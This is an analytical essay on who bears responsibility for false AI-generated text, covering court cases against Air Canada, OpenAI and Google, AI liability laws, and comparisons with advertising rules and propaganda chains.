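How much blame OpenAI deserves for the student's five invented references depends on when she asked and which version of ChatGPT she used. If OpenAI had a workable way to make the tool look up each reference and left it out to save money, it deserves some of the blame. If it had tried what was available and the tool still invented five books, it may deserve none. OpenAI would still be answerable, because nobody else can find out why its model invents references and change the training.

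## Which excuses of developers and deployers hold

A company can be answerable for its tool and still have a good excuse. A company that offers an excuse admits that something went wrong but gives a reason not to be blamed for it. Developers and deployers have four obvious excuses: the chatbot is a separate entity, they warned people, the AI acted on its own, or it hallucinated. Courts and lawmakers have dealt with the first three since 2024. Their decisions show how well the excuses withstand scrutiny, but they don't settle who is to blame, because a court may order a company to pay although it did nothing wrong, or rule for one that behaved badly when nobody can prove a loss.

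### "The chatbot is a separate entity"

If a taxi driver tells a passenger the wrong rule about airline refunds, the airline is not to blame, because the driver does not work for the airline and it has no influence over what he says. An airline might want to use the same excuse when its chatbot gives a passenger the wrong rule.

Air Canada argued something close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after his grandmother's death. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. Hong and Foster report in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the chatbot's answer was that he could apply up to 90 days after the flight. The answer included a link to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the rule was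 different. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

The airline refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words", and that a representative told Moffatt it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. He asked for $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

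Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault quotes this passage in its commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

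To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Rivers found that he had shown all five. He reasoned that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. Rivers ruled for Moffatt on 14 February 2024 and awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

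The airline's excuse fails whether the chatbot is like a web page or an employee, because the words on the airline's web page are its own, and companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. McCarthy Tétrault also points to a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made.

The tribunal had no information about what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have run on a language model. Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how carefully it had tested the chatbot, but it did not try. Although the case is good evidence about who is responsible for a company's chatbot, it is therefore much weaker evidence about how careful the company has to be.

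It is also hard to say how much blame Air Canada deserves for the wrong answer, since perhaps nobody there knew about it. Its refusal to pay is easier to judge, because by the time the airline defended the case, it had admitted that the answer was misleading, yet it still wanted a grieving customer to bear the cost.

Google has used a different version of the excuse, attributing the words to other people's websites. Its search engine shows AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, alongside the usual links. On 20 January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began by saying the publisher was indeed known for dubious business practices. It had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. Google argued that because it only displays third-party information automatically, it is liable only after somebody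 has told it of an obvious violation.

The Munich court disagreed in LG München I (2026), its ruling of 28 May. The overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. One cited page, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher. The judges concluded that the claims were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. They added that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, whose owners had never made the claims. If Google were not responsible either, the publisher would have had little protection against a false statement that was not obviously unlawful.

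The court banned Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling was interim, and Google could appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same view and lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but found that the overview in its case was not false when read in full (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may decide differently.

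A chatbot might one day be a separate legal entity. In July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If such a firm had its own money, people could sue it. But a person would still have to set it up and choose what it does. If a man gave such a firm almost no money and had it sell tax advice he knew would often be wrong, he would be to blame for the customers' losses, even if the law let him keep his savings.

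### "We warned you"

A warning can shift responsibility. If a host says that the cake contains nuts, a guest with a nut allergy who eats it anyway can hardly blame the host. The guest heard the warning, knew which food to avoid and could easily refuse it.

The usual notice that an AI tool can make mistakes is of limited help because it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. Users know there is a risk, but unless they can check each output, they can only accept that risk or go without the tool.

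*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, tested how far such a warning protects a developer. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

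On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial. Eric Goldman's blog quotes her order at length. She gave three grounds, each of which was enough on its own:

1. **No defamatory statement.** ChatGPT had warned Riehl repeatedly, and he knew from experience that it could make things up. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it, and Riehl did not believe it.
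2. **No fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters did not challenge him.
3. **No damages.** Walters admitted that the false statement had not cost him anything, and he had not asked for a retraction, which he needed to do to claim punitive damages.

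Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes generate falsehoods. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. That seems right about negligence, but it leaves open whether OpenAI could have prevented more errors at a reasonable cost, because Walters offered no evidence about that.

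Eric Goldman's blog warns against reading too much into such a weak case. If a general disclaimer always defeated a claim, nobody could win a claim over a chatbot's output. Comparing OpenAI with its industry also favours OpenAI, because a company of its size largely sets the industry's standard.

The warning matters mainly to the first ground, and it worked there partly because Riehl already knew that AI tools can invent references. A reader who didn't know this might have read the same notice and believed the summary. The warning also did nothing for Walters, who had not agreed to any terms of use. He is like a neighbour who still has a complaint when a man calls him a thief, even if the man had told his listeners that he often gets things wrong.

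Later plaintiffs have challenged this excuse by saying that readers did believe the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. If their accounts are accurate, these customers believed the results and acted on them.

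Google made the opposite claim about readers in January 2026. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that the company told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers. Google apparently said this in a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative who alleges that overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September the court let part of his case go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he has since added allegations about overviews from that month. He has not yet proved any of his allegations.

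People use AI Overviews to find things out, so the feature would be of little use to them if they took none of its answers as fact, as Google's argument implies. The Munich judges made a similar point when Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should. The judges wrote that an overview reads as a complete answer and would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. They compared its readers to people who see only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if a reader could have found the truth elsewhere.

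In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from Google's AI that, among other things, falsely connected him with sexual assault and the Capitol riot of January 2021. Google relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case continue because she had no evidence of what the disclaimers said or who had seen them. She said *Walters* was different because the judge there had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

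Starbuck is treated in the case as a public figure, so American law requires him to prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever was responsible for the statement at Google knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Knowing that it was false resembles lying, and reckless disregard resembles bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but the legal standard is harder to meet. A publisher who doesn't care enough to check is not normally reckless in law unless he seriously doubted that the statement was true.

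This is difficult to prove when nobody at the company has seen the statement. Starbuck's best argument is that he told Google. He alleges that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after the second letter. Adams did not know exactly what the letters said, but she thought they might have identified the false claims and reached people who could have stopped them.

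Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. His figure of 2,843,917 users who received false statements about him came from Google's AI, and so did his allegation that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him. Adams accepted both as possible, as she had to at this stage. But a chatbot can invent an account of its own workings just as it can invent other answers. ChatGPT's confession to Amanda Guinzburg, for example, was also false.

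A company also weakens its warning if it advertises the opposite. In October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, a notice about possible mistakes would be a poor excuse, because the company would have encouraged the same trust it warned against.

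Warnings can be much better than the usual general notice if they tell the user what to check. An AI tool can mark which sentences come from a source, or flag a listed book that it could not find. If the tool had marked five references in the student's list as unconfirmed, she would have had good reason to look them up. A developer who could easily have provided such warnings but chose a general notice has little claim to the excuse.

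### "The AI acted on its own"

A developer can truthfully say that nobody at the company chose a particular false sentence or could have predicted it. Since blame usually requires control and knowledge, this sounds like a good excuse. A company that deploys someone else's model may have even less control over the model's output.

Dog owners are in a similar position. An owner doesn't decide when his dog will bite, but he does decide whether to let it off the lead in a playground. "The dog did it on its own" is true of the bite, but it doesn't excuse his decision to let the dog off the lead. He might have a better excuse if a stranger had opened his gate, or if the bite had not caused the injury.

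California has written roughly this distinction into law. Assembly Bill 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Baker Botts notes. Under the resulting section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, justified it by citing cases in which chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

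The law still lets a defendant raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, and she falls ill. The pharmacy could argue that something else made her ill, or that the developer had hidden a known fault, but it can't avoid her claim by saying that the chatbot gave the advice on its own. She would still have to prove the rest of her case, including negligence if she alleged it.

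It is not clear how much the law changes. A defendant who may not argue that the AI acted autonomously may still try to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which is often the more serious version of the same argument. The law's effect will depend a good deal on how courts separate the two.

Courts might have rejected the defence that AB 316 bars even without the new law, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules about harm, fraud and contract can usually deal with new technologies. He thinks laws written for a particular technology tend to go out of date and to favour large companies, which can influence how lawmakers write them. This objection applies less to AB 316 than to most such laws, because AB 316 adds no technical requirements and mostly confirms that the ordinary rules apply to AI.

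As a moral excuse, "the AI acted on its own" clears a company of lying if nobody there knew what the tool would generate. It is a weak defense against an accusation of carelessness because, as Johnson argued about the program that learns to break into computers, starting something unpredictable is itself a risk.

### "It hallucinated"

Companies, journalists and judges all use "hallucination" for false output. In Scientific American, Hicks and his co-authors object that the word can shift blame away from the people who use chatbots and the people who program them. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his normally reliable sight fails as he tries to see what is in front of him. Hicks and his co-authors think a chatbot is not trying to represent the world at all, so its false output is not a failure of this kind.

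Comparing the mistake to a hallucination could excuse a company in two ways. It suggests that the mistake happened to somebody in the machine, and it makes the mistake look like a rare misfortune. People do not usually blame someone for hallucinating, or those around him for not preventing it. But developers have known for years that language models invent references, and they can influence how often this happens.

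But the word "bullshit" can draw attention away from the people responsible in the same way. Hicks and his co-authors write that ChatGPT is "just bullshitting", which makes the program the bullshitter. This may be even worse than saying that it hallucinates, because we blame people for bullshitting. A customer who hears that a chatbot hallucinated may ask who let it answer questions about refunds. If she hears that it bullshitted her, she may just blame the chatbot.

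They could reply that they also call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", and that a machine has makers and users. They also admit that treating it as a partner in conversation may be something of a pretence. This is a fair defence of the noun but not of the verb, because their own worry about giving programs agency applies to any sentence in which only the program acts.

Experiments would be needed to show whether either word changes whom people blame, and the article cites none. There is some evidence against a strong effect. Judges have penalised Stephen Aarons and other lawyers for AI "hallucinations" with no apparent difficulty in finding someone to blame, though they could identify the lawyers by their signatures. A person who gets a wrong answer in a private chat has no signature to go by, so the choice of words may matter more there.

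Mentioning the people and companies involved makes it easier to ask who is to blame. "ChatGPT hallucinated five references" and "ChatGPT bullshitted" mention only the program. "OpenAI's tool generated five references to books that do not exist, and the student handed them in without looking them up" describes what each party did, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

The excuse "it hallucinated" adds little to "it acted on its own". It explains how a false statement could arise without anyone lying. But developers or deployers who use the word today show that they know such errors occur, so they can be asked what they did about them.

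### Liability without blame

Courts can sometimes hold a company liable without deciding whether it did anything wrong. The Munich judges noted that the kind of liability they applied does not depend on fault, and Google had to stop making false statements about the publisher.

Other rules require more. The table arranges those that bear on AI text by what a claimant has to show about the company.

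| Rule | What the claimant must show about the company | Closest moral criticism |
|---|---|---|
| German injunction against a false statement | It made the statement | None needed |
| EU product liability | Its product was defective and caused the harm | None needed |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | It did not take reasonable care | Carelessness |
| Actual malice, for public figures in the US | Someone responsible knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it | Lying, or something close to bullshit |

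The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly extends product liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can presume a defect in some cases, for example when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court orders it to.

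Under the directive, a company also cannot use its terms of use to exclude this liability, and it cannot make a defective product safe merely by listing everything that might go wrong. Courts deciding whether a product is defective consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after the sale.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The woman with the two medicines might have a claim if she fell ill. Moffatt and Walters would not, because Moffatt only lost money and Walters's complaint was about his reputation.

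Even her claim would face a difficulty, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also bad information. The woman could reply that the answer came from faulty software, which the directive covers. Her reply seems stronger, because a chatbot can produce such mistakes repeatedly while the column was a single mistaken text, but courts have not yet decided the question.

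There are good reasons to make a blameless company pay. It can spread the cost over all its customers and is better able than they are to reduce the risk. Such a payment is more like insurance than punishment, and it would be unfair to treat it as proof that someone at the company behaved badly.

A company can also deserve blame without being liable. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to halve the number of false accusations its model generates, but doesn't use it because the change would delay a release. If every victim is like Walters, whose reader did not believe the accusation and who had no loss to show, nobody may be able to win a case against the company, but the victims can still reasonably blame it.

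### What deployers owe

A developer usually does not know what a particular business will use its model for. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" both for a company that develops a system and for one that puts it on the market, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The distinction is morally useful because a deployer has information and choices that a developer may lack.

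The deployer chooses what the model is used for. Air Canada knew its refund policy and decided to let a chatbot answer questions about it. The airline could have limited the chatbot to showing the relevant page, or passed such questions to its staff. OpenAI could not make this choice for every airline that might use its models. A deployer that uses a general chatbot to give advice on medicines can't excuse itself by saying that the model was not designed for that.

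A deployer can also test the tool on the questions its customers will ask. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives the wrong rule in 5% of its answers about bereavement fares. A passenger who asks once cannot know this. If the airline asks 60 questions in different words, and the errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95^60 chance, or about 95%, of getting at least one wrong answer. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would need about 600 questions for the same chance. Even that would take the airline a few days at most, and it could automate much of the work. The airline knows the right answer, so it doesn't need an expert to recognise a wrong one.

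Testing in advance will not catch everything, so a deployer also has to correct the errors it learns about. The Munich publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges observed that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, but had not done so even after the complaint.

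By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed to tell readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so a correction was evidently possible. Generated answers are harder to correct than web pages because the tool may repeat the falsehood in different words. A deployer may have to block answers on a subject until it finds the cause. But after a clear complaint, it can no longer say that it did not know about the falsehood.

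Correcting the tool also does not help people who have already relied on it. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot might have helped the next passenger, but Moffatt had already paid the full fare. A deployer that can identify the people it misled owes them at least the truth, and often a refund.

Organisations that publish AI-assisted text have similar duties, although strictly they are users of the tool, since they pass on only its text. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a review of an automated system for penalising people on welfare, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, including a book supposedly by a colleague of his. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

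The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had confirmed some of the references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version of the report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The firm did not say whether the model had produced the errors, but models commonly make errors of that kind. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

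Deloitte is harder to excuse than most users of AI tools. It chose to use the model for a report to a government, had the staff to check the references, and was being paid for its expertise. It did correct the report and return some of the money, as an answerable party should. But it was Rudge who found the errors, after the department had published the report, even though the department had paid Deloitte to check it.

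## What advertising and propaganda show about shared responsibility

Deloitte wrote a report containing invented references and a government department published it, so both organisations put those references in front of readers. Advertising has divided work between organisations for much longer. A manufacturer pays for an advertisement, an agency writes it, and a newspaper or website carries it, with rules about what each is responsible for. Propaganda often involves a similar series of parties, but it has fewer rules and at least one party usually wants to stay hidden.

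### Why Frankfurt chose advertising

Frankfurt counts advertising and public relations, along with politics, among the "most indisputable and classic paradigms" of bullshit. People in advertising can be extremely careful, using market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word and image right. Frankfurt thinks they are still trying to get away with something, like a craftsman who cuts corners where nobody will look. They take care over the effect on the audience but don't have to take any over accuracy.

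The same could be true of an AI developer. Training a model on people's ratings is a little like market research, because the company learns which answers people like and adjusts its product. Hard work of this kind is evidence of concern for truth only if some of it goes into checking whether the answers are true.

The philosophy paper *Bullshit Advertising* gives some everyday examples. A company that plays the recording "your call is important to us" has probably not decided to lie to anyone, but it cares only about the impression the message makes. The executives behind the McDonald's slogan "You deserve a break today" presumably had no opinion on whether any particular customer deserved one. On the paper's definition, a person bullshits when four things are true:

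- She asserts something, openly or by implication.
- She lets a competing interest, such as sales, outweigh or replace an impartial interest in whether it is true.
- She has no good excuse for this.
- If she asserts it openly, she does not believe it is false, since that would make it a lie.

An advertiser can therefore care about truth to some extent and still bullshit, as long as sales come first.

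The definition is meant to exclude people who are unable to care about truth, such as a man whose mental illness makes him rave. It would therefore also exclude chatbots if they can't care about truth. But Robison-Greene (2025) argues in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* that chatbots are bullshitters by nature because they can't care about anything, including truth. She calls them "virtual wantons", after Frankfurt's term for a being that acts on its desires without reflecting on whether it wants to have them.

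The two papers disagree about whether "bullshitter" has to be an accusation. Calling an advertising agency a bullshitter normally is an accusation, since its staff could have cared about the truth. Frankfurt's examples of wantons are animals and very young children, and we don't usually accuse them of bullshitting. If Robison-Greene is right that chatbots are wantons too, that seems a better reason to look for the bullshitter among the people involved than to accuse the chatbot.

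### The Marlboro cowboy

In 2002 Frankfurt discussed Marlboro's cigarette advertisements, whose message was that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Hicks and his co-authors doubt that this example fits Frankfurt's claim that a bullshitter always hides what he is up to. People expect advertisers to say misleading things, and it is hard to believe that Marlboro's advertisers were pretending to think smokers are brave. They may only have wanted people to associate the brand with cowboys, which can work on someone who would laugh at the idea that smokers are brave. Hicks and his co-authors therefore class such advertising as soft bullshit.

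This seems right about the cowboy but not about advertising in general. If a cigarette advertisement said that doctors had found the brand easier on the throat, it would depend on readers taking this as a report of doctors' findings. One campaign could contain both kinds of claim, so we have to ask what readers expect of each.

The same goes for AI text. Somebody who asks a chatbot for ten bakery slogans does not expect it to check whether the bread is heavenly, and nobody is misled about what it is doing. The teacher who reads the student's essay, however, expects the writer to have cared whether the books exist. The woman who asks about two medicines is in between. She knows she is using a program but assumes somebody built it to give correct answers.

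If everyone expected chatbots to be indifferent to truth, chatbots' answers would mislead fewer people about what chatbots do, and there would be less hard bullshit. But readers would still need to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. Knowing what advertisements are for doesn't make people immune to them, either. Marlboro presumably sold a lot of cigarettes to people who knew they were looking at an advertisement.

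British advertising rules, published by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), allow "puffery", meaning obvious exaggerations and other claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, provided they do not materially mislead. For example, a café can presumably call its coffee the best in the universe. In October 2025 the ASA dealt with an advertisement for a business course that promised £20,000 to £30,000 a month for four hours of work a day. The advertisement also stated that such incomes were possible but not typical. The ASA considered that this qualification contradicted the main claims, which exaggerated what people typically got out of the course.

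Puffery is harmless only when readers can recognise the exaggeration from the claim itself. They can't do this with an invented reference, which has an author, a title and a year like a real one. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes therefore doesn't turn its false answers into puffery. If the answers sound certain, the notice is more like the qualification in the course advertisement.

### What the client, the agency and the medium answer for

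The International Chamber of Commerce has had an advertising code since 1937. The current edition, ICC (2024), gives the main responsibility to the marketer, the company whose product is advertised, which keeps that responsibility even if it outsources the work. Everyone else who contributes is responsible in proportion to their participation, influence, control and expected knowledge. Agencies must take due care, and publishers and platforms should reject advertisements that "can readily be seen to breach the Code".

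The code is voluntary, although national bodies apply versions of it and courts may refer to it. American law has more force. According to the FTC, an advertiser must have evidence for a claim before the advertisement runs. This comes close to a rule against bullshit. A company that calls its hairspray safe for the ozone layer without checking breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

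An advertising agency must check the information behind a claim itself and may not rely on the client's assurance. To decide whether the agency is liable, the FTC considers how much the agency helped prepare the advertisement and whether it knew or should have known that the claims were false or deceptive. In its guide to advertising on the internet, the FTC gives website designers the same duty to check claims.

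Suppose a vitamin company tells its agency that the pills prevent colds, and the copywriter believes this and writes "Never catch a cold again". Her sincerity does not excuse the agency, because it should have asked for the studies. If the client had supplied a convincing forged study, the agency might have a much better defence. A "should have known" standard therefore distinguishes careless agencies from deceived ones without requiring anyone to find out what the copywriter was thinking. This is an advantage over Frankfurt's test, which depends on her attitude.

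The user of an AI tool is partly like an advertising client, and the developer is partly like the agency. The table shows where the comparison holds and where it doesn't.

| Role in advertising | Main duty | Closest party for AI text | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Have evidence for every claim | The user who passes the text on, or a deployer such as an airline | A client should know its product, but users often ask because they don't know the answer |
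| Agency | Check the client's evidence | The developer | An agency knows its client and the advertisement, but a developer usually sees neither the request nor the text |
| Medium | Reject what plainly breaks the rules | The website or journal that carries the text | The student is both client and medium when she hands in her essay |

The airline fits best because it knows its refund policy and benefits from the chatbot. It can't avoid responsibility by buying the chatbot from another company.

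The student fits the advertising comparison less well because she gets her references from the tool, whereas a vitamin company gives its agency the facts to put into words. But both the agency and the student have to check what they are given, because people who put someone else's claims before the public shouldn't just take them on trust.

An agency can also turn down a client. A developer can refuse whole categories of requests, but nobody at OpenAI read the student's request and decided to accept it. In a private chat the comparison hardly applies, because the woman with the two medicines would be both the agency's client and the only person to see its advertisement. She is more like someone who has bought a faulty product.

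The ICC's code asks companies that make AI tools for marketing to provide "reasonable transparency" to the marketer, who is responsible for the results. *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026), the ICC's guide to applying the code, adds that using AI does not absolve marketers of responsibility, and that a false claim is ordinarily still misleading even if the advertisement discloses the use of AI. The guide also asks companies how they will verify AI-generated claims and keep the evidence for them.

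Transparency may be enough when a tool only rewords what the marketer typed, but it seems too little when the tool makes up the claim, as Rytr's did when it wrote that the dog was shedding less. The code's principle that responsibility grows with influence and control suggests that the toolmaker should bear more responsibility in that case.

### Assistants that carry advertising

The comparison with advertising became more literal on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some adult users in the United States on its Free and Go tiers (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 31 August, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October the programme covered 89 countries.

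OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that selects advertisements runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay the answer. One part of the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements, and a language model also interprets the conversation and suggests candidates.

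If the separation holds, ChatGPT resembles a newspaper that prints advertisements next to its articles. The separation is worth having, since models produced more bullshit when researchers told them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. But it applies to how the system generates each reply, not to what OpenAI will reward in training. A company that earns money from advertisements has some reason to prefer answers that keep people chatting, even if no advertiser influences those answers. This is a reason to keep testing the answers, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has let advertising affect them.

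Sponsored Agents, a newer product, are harder to compare with a newspaper. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of them in September. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. A Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), adds that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. OpenAI's tools can also suggest text and images to an advertiser who enters a web address or a goal, and can adapt the wording of an advertisement to the conversation.

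If a mattress company sponsors an AI agent that tells a customer the mattress will cure his back pain, the company is the client. OpenAI is the medium because it carries the advertisement. But if its model also wrote the claim, OpenAI did some of an advertising agency's work too, and could hardly defend itself by saying that it only printed what the client sent.

A newspaper can read an advertisement before printing it, but the customer may be the first person to read what the agent generates. OpenAI and the mattress company would therefore have to test the agent beforehand and review samples of its conversations afterwards. The "should have known" standard could still apply to both companies, for example if twenty customers had already complained that the agent promised cures. It is unclear whether the FTC would treat OpenAI as an agency, a medium or neither.

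The label helps, because the customer knows that somebody is trying to sell him a mattress. It excuses the enthusiasm people expect from a salesman, but not inventing the results of a medical trial.

### Four people behind one piece of propaganda

Communication scholars have often treated advertising as a kind of propaganda. Aronczyk (2022), in *Advertising and its Adversaries*, calls this a dominant tendency in the field and connects it with the periods after the two world wars, when ideas about "the masses" and psychological manipulation flourished. Both advertising and propaganda use text for its effect on an audience, but an advertiser normally wants people to know what it is selling, while a propagandist may need to hide who is speaking. The ICC's code does not cover political campaigns. There are good reasons to be wary of letting a business organisation or a regulator judge political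 claims, but the exclusion leaves campaigns without the code's neat division of responsibility among client, agency and medium.

Suppose a minister wants people in a neighbouring country to distrust their elections. He orders a story that officials in a small town burned ballots, which he knows is false. A freelance writer needs the money and writes the story without asking whether it is true. The owner of a news site publishes it because it will attract readers. A retired teacher believes it and sends it to her friends.

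The minister is lying, although he wrote none of the text. The writer is a bullshitter, and so is the site owner if he would have published the story whether or not it was true. The teacher is neither a liar nor a bullshitter, though she may have been careless. All four helped to spread the same sentence, so it makes little sense to ask whether the sentence itself is a lie, bullshit or an honest error. Frankfurt's remark about repeated bullshit doesn't settle the question either, because this story began with someone who paid close attention to the truth to hide it.

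Site owners and platforms often present themselves as mere carriers. Robison-Greene disputes this for social media companies, arguing that they profit from bullshit because the kind people consume helps predict how they will vote or what they will buy. This is a plausible account of the companies' incentives, but showing that a particular company left a particular story up for that reason would take more evidence.

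Under the definition in *Bullshit Advertising*, the teacher could be a bullshitter even if she sincerely believed the story. A sincere believer can be one if she came to her belief by putting some other interest ahead of the truth, and the paper suggests believers in astrology as an example. A five-year-old who repeats her parents' views in kindergarten is not a bullshitter, but the teacher would be if she believed the story mainly because it suited her politics. "Careless" describes her well enough, and I think most people would say that "bullshitter" stretches the word too far because, unlike the freelance writer, she cares whether officials burned the ballots.

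### Influence operations that used AI text

In an operation of this kind, an AI tool can replace the freelance writer, which removes a person who might have refused the work or told others about it. A language model may refuse a request, but it will not contact a newspaper afterwards. Lyudmila Savchuk had worked for a Russian company in St Petersburg that paid people to post political comments under false names, and in 2015 she told journalists what went on there.

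OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. The operators used the models for tasks such as writing comments and articles, translating them and correcting their grammar. OpenAI found no sign that its models had substantially increased the operations' audiences. In one case, an operator posted a comment on Telegram that contained the model's refusal to play the character he had asked for. He had evidently not read the comment before posting it, which makes this a clear case of someone not caring what a text said.

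The STOIC case also shows how hard it can be to identify the person at the start of the chain. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the firm's campaign, which used fake accounts to influence American lawmakers over the war in Gaza. The ministry denied it. Someone who saw one of the comments might have worked out that the account was fake, but would not have known about the firm or its client.

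In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian propaganda operation. After the site started using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, though the experiment didn't measure how many of the site's real readers changed their minds.

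The operators in these cases are much easier to judge than the student because they chose the purpose, and often the claims, and hid who was speaking. This is true whether or not the model can assert anything. OpenAI is like an agency with millions of clients, most of whom it never looks at. It can't know what they are all doing, but it has records of their requests. Once those records show signs of an influence operation, it is fair to judge OpenAI by what it should have known, and it should at least close the accounts.

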